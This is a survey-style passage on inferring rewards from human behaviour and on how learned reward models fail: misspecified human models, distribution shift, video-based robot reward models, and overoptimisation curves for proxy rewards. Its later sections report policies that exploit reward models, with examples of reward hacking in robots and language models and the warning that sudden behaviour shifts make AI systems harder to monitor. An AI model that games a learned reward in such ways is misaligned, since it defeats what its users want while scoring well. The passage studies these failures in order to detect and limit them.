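average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

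where c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a squared error of 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2 in the weights. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the typical error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

With plenty of data, the robot's model at the true weights fits the person's choices worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred weights can't fit better than a perfect model, so the true weights fit worse than the inferred ones by at most this divergence. If the divergence is small and the fit worsens quickly away from the inferred weights, the true weights must be close to them.

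The bound needs two assumptions. First, the evidence must single out one set of weights under the correct human model, which rules out the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Second, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards as the weights change (strong log-concavity). Roughly, an option that becomes less likely to be chosen as a weight rises must not become more likely again as it rises further. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla.

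Hong and colleagues found a nine-square grid where moving up is best when the reward weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A robot that sees the person move up therefore has two separate ranges to choose from, and a small error in its model of the person could make it choose the wrong one.

They also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds can be extremely loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a person whose discount factor is 0.9 when the robot assumes 0.98, their formula allows a divergence of up to 1,200 nats. The formula shows that the error disappears as the bias does, but gives no useful limit on the size of the error.

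Their experiments are better evidence about ordinary biases. In three grid worlds, the robot inferred the value of a goal from simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over their own movements. In a Moon-landing game, it inferred the position of the landing pad. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the robot's model of the person diverged from the person's actual behaviour.

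Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated that program as the true human policy. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model of the human moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

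Each of these tests had only one unknown number, so they provide little evidence about rewards with many weights. They also measured errors in the inferred reward, not regret. Hong and colleagues do not prove a bound on regret, because in some environments a small difference between rewards can lead to a large difference in outcome. An accurate human model therefore makes a good reward estimate more likely, but maximising that estimate may still be unsafe.

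### Short-sighted people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. In their example, a simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and the robot tries to infer how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. The robot therefore learns more from the short-sighted driver, even though that driver behaves worse.

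The robot started with four equally likely candidate rewards, which is 1.39 nats of uncertainty. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead removed only 0.004 nats, compared with 0.56 for a five-step planner and 0.70 for a three-step planner. In these tests, the robot's model of the driver used the correct number of planning steps.

Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person picks the better option every time, whether it is slightly better or much better. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. How often they make mistakes therefore shows how strong their preference is. Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems. For seven of them, some degree of the bias led to better inference than perfect rationality.

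The benefit depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1 point, and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. A short-sighted person doesn't consider the distant reward, so they take the nearby one in either case. A robot that knows this will still consider both values equally likely after seeing the choice.

A robot that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 would instead expect the person to take the nearby reward only 5% of the time if the distant one were worth 4, and 50% of the time if both were worth 1. After seeing the person choose the nearby reward once, the robot gives a 9% probability to the distant reward being worth 4. After a second identical choice, that probability falls below 1%. If the distant reward is worth 4, the robot would have done better to ignore both choices. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations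 that treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than keeping the prior.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a similar mistake about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After watching her wait for six days, a robot that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the robot concludes that her choices are mostly random and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares. A robot that allows for a bias towards immediate comfort never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

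Checking how well the robot predicts people won't reliably expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts correctly on 99% of the days. But if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the model would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring work.

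The robot may not need an exact model of the person's bias. In many of Chan and colleagues' experiments, a robot that knew the type of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. To learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one, the robot needs a more precise model. The experiments used only simulated people.

### What else the person could have done

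A choice is evidence about a person's preferences only in relation to the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

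The robot can even infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one simulation, the person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly believes that the other options were shorter routes with less lava. The person appears to have rejected those routes, so the robot infers that the person wants both a long journey and plenty of lava.

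*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright, but cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the person wanting the coffee upright or spilled, and each quarter of a cup counts for 1 point. With β = 1, the robot's conclusion about what the person wants depends on which demonstrations its model treats as possible.

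| Amounts the robot thinks the person could have spilled | Probability that they want the coffee upright |
|---|---|
| None, a quarter, half, three quarters or all | 12% |
| Three quarters or all (correct) | 73% |
| Only three quarters | 50% |

If the robot assumes that all five amounts were possible, two more identical demonstrations reduce the 12% to 0.2%. The person is repeating the demonstration to teach the task, but each repetition makes the robot more confident that they want the coffee spilled.

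Jonnavittula and Losey argue that a robot should underestimate what the person could have done. If the person always gives the best demonstration they can, that demonstration is also the best in any smaller set of options that contains it. The true reward then remains a possible explanation, and at worst the robot learns nothing. A robot that overestimates the person's abilities may rule out the true reward and become certain of a wrong one.

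The method applies this by comparing each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as a noisier version or one with fewer joystick commands. Ten people taught a real seven-jointed robot arm three tasks that were hard to demonstrate properly. The method led to a more accurate reward and lower regret than assuming that people could give any demonstration. Under that assumption, the robot learned to copy their mistakes.

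Freedman and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that designers err towards a larger set, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In their simulations, adding options to the robot's set was harmless or slightly helpful on average when the person could give the best demonstration. When the person could not, the added options caused an average regret of 0.23 relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. The average rose to 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the robot's set also left out some of the person's real options. Those missing options matter because the worse alternatives a person rejected show what they were trying to avoid. A sensible set should therefore include plausible worse alternatives but leave out better ones that the person may not have noticed or been able to perform.

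### Misjudging how reliable the person is

Even if noisy rationality is the right model, the robot may have the wrong value of β. Suppose a person with β = 1 prefers A to B by 1 point but picks B by mistake, as they would 27% of the time. Before seeing this choice, the robot thinks a 1-point preference in either direction is equally likely. If it assumes β = 1, it becomes 73% confident that the person prefers B. It becomes more than 99% confident if it assumes β = 5, but only 55% confident if it assumes β = 0.2.

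Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β, the person's rationality level, did more harm than underestimating it. If β is too high, the robot treats the person's mistakes as deliberate choices and becomes confident in the wrong reward, whereas too low a value makes it learn slowly. They recommend a low value when a good estimate isn't available.

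Researchers estimated the rationality parameter β by giving people a known reward to pursue and measuring how well they did. In simulations, this improved reward inference even for some systematic biases, including short-sightedness. It didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes, and knowing the true bias often worked much better. A study with seven people in a simple navigation game also supported fitting β, particularly for demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. The best β can differ between kinds of evidence, since someone who steers badly may still be good at judging which of two routes is better.

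### Whether there is a single reward to infer

People may not have a reward function. A reward function puts all outcomes on one scale, so anyone who has one cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If someone did choose in a circle like this, a robot that assumed noisy rationality would best fit their choices by giving all three options equal rewards. It would wrongly conclude that the person didn't care which one they got.

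Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more fundamental objection. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. A system that moderates online content, for example, has to balance free expression against users' safety, and Spizzirri thinks no correct weights exist for doing so. Hard choices give this view some support. Slightly improving one of two options often doesn't settle the choice, though it would if they were exactly tied on a single scale.

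One reply is to give the robot several rewards and rule out only the options that another option beats on every reward. Spizzirri answers that this postpones the problem, because the robot must still pick one of the remaining options by weighting the rewards, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. That is true, but people facing the same choice have the same problem. Even without a perfect ranking, a robot can still avoid the clearly bad options. Philosophers also dispute Berlin's claim, which Spizzirri treats as established.

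Another reply is that a reward function can usefully summarise someone's choices without corresponding to anything in their head. Armstrong and Mindermann call economists' practice of inferring preferences from choices an often acceptable approximation, as long as we don't assume that people wanted their failures. Three weights may describe how someone likes their coffee carried, even if no function could describe everything they value. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and objects mainly to using one in autonomous systems.

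A robot can predict a person's choices accurately and still not know how to help them. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he expects to relapse. A reward for smoking predicts his choices in a wide range of situations, but a robot that offered him cigarettes might not be serving his values. More data about such choices would not show whether he values smoking or is simply addicted.

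Some researchers propose learning instead from the choices people make after they have had time to think, taken advice or tried the alternatives. The reward would then summarise what a person wants on reflection. Steinhardt and Evans considered it difficult to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so reflection may not produce a single answer.

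## Behaviours unlike any the person has judged

Even if the robot has the right model of the person, and the person never makes a mistake, the inferred reward can be wrong about behaviour nobody has judged. A learned reward is usually most accurate for behaviour that resembles the examples it came from. A robot that maximises it looks for the behaviour with the highest score, which may be very different from those examples. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this kind of change between the data a system learned from and the situations it later meets.

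Suppose a robot arm is learning to feed someone with a spoon. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, counted as negative when the spoon is past the mouth, towards the back of the head. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. In nearly every attempt the person judges, the spoon stays in front of the face, where a learned reward of −d would give the same scores as −|d|. But −d keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth, so at 20 centimetres behind it, −d is +20 while the true reward is −20.

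Engineers usually test a learned reward on held-out comparisons, which are judgements they kept back from training. These normally come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. If 2% of the comparisons involve a spoon behind the mouth, a reward that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is still 98% accurate. A robot that maximises that reward would put the spoon behind the person's head every time.

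### Accurate rewards and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this error in a simulated feeding task. The researchers were studying causal confusion, in which a learned reward depends on something that accompanies good behaviour instead of on what makes it good. Their other two main tasks, also simulated, were moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

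Each task had a known true reward. The researchers produced 324 attempts of varying quality by replacing none, some or all of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. They then fitted a neural network to these comparisons and trained a new policy to maximise the network's output.

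| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. In feeding, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. The poor results therefore came from the learned reward, not from a weak search.

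In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Faster joint speeds were associated with slightly higher true rewards in the training data, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed so far beyond anything in the data that, even with this small weight, speed outweighed everything else. The same network had correctly scored a folded arm that wasn't spinning below one that reached the target.

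Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the reward needs.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour the robot produced when it maximised the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598). Choosing between the networks by their distance on the training data would therefore have favoured the one that was less accurate on the robot's resulting behaviour.

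More comparisons helped in one of the three tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Over the same range, success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and scratching barely improved. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons, its learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse policy, probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

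Tien and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty for behaviour unlike the training data, and the results got worse. The penalty came from another learned network, which gave the robot a second set of errors to exploit. They suggest that other penalties might work.

These networks were tiny by current standards, so the success rates do not show how often a modern reward model fails. The comparison between accuracy and behaviour is still informative, because the researchers had ruled out the usual explanations, careless judges and scarce data.

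### Training a new policy on an old reward

Many systems learn the reward and the policy together. The robot acts, a person compares clips of what it did, and the system updates the reward before training the policy further. If the final policy behaves well, developers may conclude that the reward is right.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. They used HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated comparisons, and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

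The number of comparisons was the same throughout, but when the original policy trained for longer, most of the clips showed good running and few showed the stages between bad and good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the resulting rewards therefore guided a new policy poorly, since it starts out running badly.

A grid world with two rooms shows the problem more directly. The robot earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the original policy rarely left it, and the comparisons contained little about the outer room. Some reward networks gave squares there high scores that the data didn't support. New policies trained on a single network were erratic, and some earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, each fitted to a different sample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The networks' errors differed where they had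 no data, so averaging made a falsely high score less likely.

A reward can therefore lead one policy to good behaviour without correctly describing what the person wants. This matters whenever engineers reuse a reward for a new robot or a stronger search method. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments were simple and that averaging may not solve the problem at a larger scale. In another small grid world, they found that longer training caused no such failure.

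### Reward models that watch video

In 2026, several groups trained robots using scores from vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The model scores a video of the robot's attempt against the written instruction. One model can cover thousands of tasks, so nobody has to write or learn a new reward for each. But it also has to judge scenes and robots unlike any in its training data.

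Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built a benchmark of 2,831 videos of real robots, with human-checked scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Of the 22 models they tested, their own, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. The average error was 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, and 1.61 for the worst model. Accuracy varied widely between sets of videos. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place videos and by 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

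The researchers then used three sources of reward to train a physical robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. The table gives its success rate over 20 trials of each task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

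All three rewards helped somewhat, and the more accurate of the two models helped more. In the drawer task, the gap between RoboReward and the person is only two trials out of 20, so it could be due to chance. The off-the-shelf models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.83) in simulation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success of policies trained on it. This need not contradict the results of Tien and colleagues, because the two groups compared different things. Lee and colleagues included an untrained model and early versions of their trained ones, so accuracy varied a great deal. Accuracy is useful for rejecting bad reward models, but much less useful for choosing among models that all score above 90%. Their robots also started from a competent policy, and training could adjust only the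 random input to that policy. This probably kept the robots closer to familiar behaviour than training a policy from scratch would have.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, give another example of a crude reward that still helps. They trained a model to estimate how far a task had progressed, with labels based on the order of frames in demonstrations. It picked the exact answer out of eleven only 14% of the time, but the labels were rough, since a robot can pause or make a mistake halfway through. Policies trained on its scores still did better than imitation alone in simulation and in four tasks on physical robots. In the physical tasks, the scores only determined how much weight to give each part of the existing recordings, so the robot had little chance to find new behaviour with inflated scores.

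### False successes

A reward model that marks failed attempts as successful is especially harmful in training, because the robot learns to repeat them. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this error occurred in a system that trains a robot arm partly on attempts generated as video. A video-prediction model generates the attempts, a vision-language model selects those it classifies as successful, and the policy learns to imitate them.

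The researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand, 22 as successes and 18 as failures. When they asked the reward model for a yes or no, it classed 8 of the failures as successes. They then counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

| Rule | True successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple yes or no | 15 of 22 | 8 of 18 | 35% |
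| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 17% |

The threshold halved the share of failures in the data that the policy would imitate, but also rejected a third of the true successes that the simple rule had accepted. That trade is reasonable when more attempts are easy to generate. Over two rounds, the full system raised average success on five physical tasks from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for imitating only successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so how much it contributed to this improvement is unknown.

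### Policies that exploit the reward model

The false successes in VLAW were errors in judging attempts, and they don't show that a policy had learned to seek out such errors. Researchers have documented few cases of policies doing so with robot reward models in 2026, and the clearest come from training in simulation.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgement of success. The model often classified an attempt as successful when the arm had merely picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. To fix this, the researchers automatically rewrote the model's instruction until the model gave fewer false successes on three to ten demonstrations. They cut each demonstration short at many points to get examples of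 unfinished work. The new instructions improved learning in several simulated tasks, and the method also worked on a physical arm that put a lid on a pot.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which the robot makes a particular mistake more often as it gets better at its task. The robot was instructed to open the middle of several drawers. The researchers trained policies in simulation against Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. They then ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

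| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own record of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled how often the physical arm opened the wrong drawer. Training on RoboReward 8B had a similar effect in simulation.

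Two common checks would have missed this. Task success rose during training, and Robometer appeared accurate. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. But if the failure is one where the arm opened the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, close to chance. Most failures achieved nothing and were easy to recognise, so they kept the overall figure high.

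The mistake can spread even if the wrong drawer scores no higher than the right one. Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the ideal policy reweights the starting policy's behaviours by exp(reward/τ). Suppose τ is 0.5 and the average scores are 0.6 for the right drawer, 0.55 for the wrong one and 0.1 for achieving nothing. If these outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69%, and we treat each as having a single score, they end at 31%, 23% and 46%. Opening either drawer becomes more common, while achieving nothing becomes less common.

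Whether the person is worse off depends on how much they mind the mistake. Suppose opening the right drawer earns 1 point, achieving nothing earns 0, and opening the wrong drawer loses c points. On the physical arm, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 15.9, so the person is worse off if c is above about 0.42. The penalty would probably be that high for a medicine cabinet, but might not be for a kitchen drawer.

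Luo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a check that engineers can run before training. An outcome should become more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. In a second task, where the arm had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. Training raised these from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. Someone must first sort the robot's failures into types, so the check can miss a mistake nobody thought to look for.

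They fixed this by redrawing each video with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then scoring it again. Opening the wrong drawer can't increase the robot's reward if that drawer doesn't move in the video being scored. In simulation, this raised success to 31.3% and left wrong-drawer openings at 16.0%.

### Telling the causes apart

The failures in this section have at least three causes: features that varied together in training, features that never varied, and errors in perceiving what happened.

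| Cause | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Features varied together | The spoon got closer to the mouth as it moved towards the back of the head | The reward follows the wrong feature in new examples that separate the two |
| A feature never varied | None of the routes the person judged went over a laptop | The feature is constant in the data, and equally accurate rewards disagree once it changes |
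| Perception error | A reward model gives a closed drawer full marks | The score becomes correct when the model receives the facts in another form |

Features that vary together can mislead even a system that receives the true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Moving the coin shows which one an agent learned. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar test, in which a learned reward closely matched the true one in the original grid world but, in a modified version, would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

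Disagreement between networks is a good warning sign when a feature never varied, as in the outer room of McKinney and colleagues' grid world. But when features varied together, the networks may still agree, because they could all learn the same slight link between joint speed and reward and so give the spinning arm a high score.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt at opening a drawer. To look for perception errors, Lee and colleagues then asked it to describe the video. It said the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box, neither of which the video clearly showed. This suggests that the model was wrong about what happened rather than about what counts as success, though a description produced separately may not reflect what determined the score.

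The wrong-drawer failures are harder to classify. Robometer may not have correctly identified the middle drawer, or it may have learned that any opening drawer is a good sign. Asking it which drawer had opened would help distinguish between these explanations.

### More data and fresh feedback

When features usually vary together, more data of the same kind can help if it contains enough exceptions. That may be why feeding improved with more comparisons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make better use of the exceptions in language-model data, where longer or more flattering answers can score well regardless of quality. The method splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and uses only one to determine the reward. Training removes information about people's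 preferences from the other part, which is meant to hold features such as length. This reduced the influence of length and flattery, but no method of this kind can separate two features that always occur together.

If a feature never varied, as with the laptop, someone has to supply examples in which it changes. Most recordings available to Lee and colleagues were successful demonstrations, so the video nearly always matched the instruction. They created failures by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out, and by cutting videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On videos from a robot platform whose training data already included real failures, the error stayed at about 0.8, so a test on that platform alone would have missed the problem.

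Fresh feedback on the robot's own behaviour is more efficient in principle, because maximisation leads the robot to the behaviours whose scores most need checking. VLAW provides some evidence for this, although it concerns the video-prediction model and not the reward. After training on expert attempts, that model wrongly predicted success in 11 of 20 failed interactions with objects. This fell to 1 of 20 after it also trained on the robot's own attempts.

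Tien and colleagues had less success correcting a learned reward this way. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new attempts by the latest policy, then adjusted both the reward and the policy. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward stayed accurate on test comparisons. The experiment was preliminary and continued from the faulty reward instead of starting again, so it doesn't show that fresh feedback cannot work. McKinney and colleagues found that even when such feedback produces a good policy, the next policy trained on the same reward may perform badly.

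Neither remedy is enough if the reward model cannot detect the relevant fact. In one version of Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received information about where the food went. Without it, success fell to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. More judgements from the same person could not have fixed this, because the network had no input that recorded the spill. When the information is present but the model misclassifies it, labelled examples can improve its accuracy. Using the same model to score the robot's new behaviour may only repeat the mistake. A stricter threshold removes doubtful successes, but it still accepts a closed drawer that the model confidently scores as open. A person watching the drawer, or a sensor on it, would catch that error.

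Collecting new feedback on a physical robot also has a drawback, because the robot must act before anyone can judge what it did. McKinney and colleagues mention an alternative by Reddy and co-workers, who ask people to judge hypothetical behaviour generated by a model. The robot can then learn not to spill coffee on a laptop without spilling any, but only if the model predicts the spill.

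## How true performance changes as optimisation increases

Anyone who uses a learned reward has to decide how hard to maximise it, for example by choosing n in best-of-n sampling. To find the best setting by experiment, researchers need true rewards for many behaviours. Asking people for that many judgements is expensive, so most experiments use gold rewards from a large reward model instead.

### Experiments with a gold reward

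In these experiments, the gold model first compares pairs of answers to the same question, as a human annotator would. Researchers then train a smaller reward model, the proxy, to predict those comparisons. Finally, they optimise a language model using only the proxy's scores, and record the gold model's scores along the way to measure how well the optimisation works.

In the first large study of this kind, Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, and kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing.

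The design cannot show how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that human annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended, a problem their experiment leaves out. The gold model and the proxy may also share errors. If both score long answers too highly, the gold reward may keep rising as answers get longer, even after a real person would have started to like them less. The results would then make heavy optimisation look safer than it is. The systems also only write text, so the results don't show how hard an engineer should optimise a robot arm.

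### Rising and falling gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. They described the curves with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and R is the gain in gold reward over that policy:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

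The table shows the best-of-n curve for made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence in nats | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, so the formulas don't explain why the curve bends. But in one real test, the best-of-n formula, fitted to data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

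Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the optimiser's curse with independent normal errors could not have caused it.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

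Rafailov and co-workers later found a similar decline in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The decline could begin before training had gone through the data once. The survey also reports that reward models predict preferences better if they write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. This advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when a policy is optimised against them.

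### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan and co-workers (2022) studied how the true reward changes as the agent becomes more capable. They used hand-written proxies and varied the size of the agent's model, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

In some cases, once capability passed a threshold, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and co-workers called these changes phase transitions and warned that they make AI systems harder to monitor. Such a drop would be hard to predict from measurements of weaker agents, even if a smooth curve fitted those measurements well. As a partial remedy, Pan and co-workers proposed detectors for anomalous policies.

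Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is reassuring, although two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold at a larger size.

### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the shapes the curve can take. They define the hacking threshold as the amount of optimisation beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. For best-of-n sampling, the threshold is a value of n.

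Their analysis ranks all the answers a language model might give by proxy reward, from the lowest percentile to the highest. As n increases, best-of-n sampling picks answers from higher percentiles. In their main example, the true reward peaks at 1 around the 92nd percentile and falls to 0 at the top. The average true reward is 0.19 for a single random answer. It rises to 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 when n is 100 and 0.03 when n is 1,000. The hacking threshold is therefore about 12.

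The main theorem shows that as optimisation increases, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which of these happens depends on how the proxy and the true reward are related at the two ends of the ranking.

| Case | Higher proxy reward among the worst-scoring answers means | Higher proxy reward among the top-scoring answers means | Average true reward as optimisation increases |
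|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Better answers | Better answers | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Better answers | Worse answers | Rises, then falls |
| "Reward grokking" | Worse answers | Better answers | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Worse answers | Worse answers | Falls |

Khalaf and colleagues call this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but only one of the four cases meets their definition of reward hacking, and in another the person gains from every increase in n. The theorem limits the shape of the curve but does not show that the curve must eventually fall. Wang and colleagues go further and call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee", but neither this theorem nor the experiments establish that.

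Even the theorem limiting the curve's shape needs an extra condition. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails in a simple case. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. The correct answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward, plus the top 0.1%. One random answer is correct 40% of the time. Best-of-n sampling is correct 61% of the time with 3 answers, 7% with 30, and 63% with 1,000. The curve rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points.

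The theorem does hold for best-of-n sampling if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. This condition may often be roughly true, but a developer who has only proxy scores cannot check it.

### Tuning the amount of optimisation

If the curve has a single peak, a developer can search for it. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates how the average true reward would change with slightly more optimisation and looks for the setting where that change is zero. It works for best-of-n sampling and two variants.

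Soft best-of-n sampling draws n answers and chooses one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A second setting controls how strongly it favours them, so n can be large without heavy optimisation. Best-of-Poisson sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer but chooses n at random. When the proxy's scores are spread evenly, this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. A developer can therefore use it to estimate the effects of different KL penalty strengths without any training.

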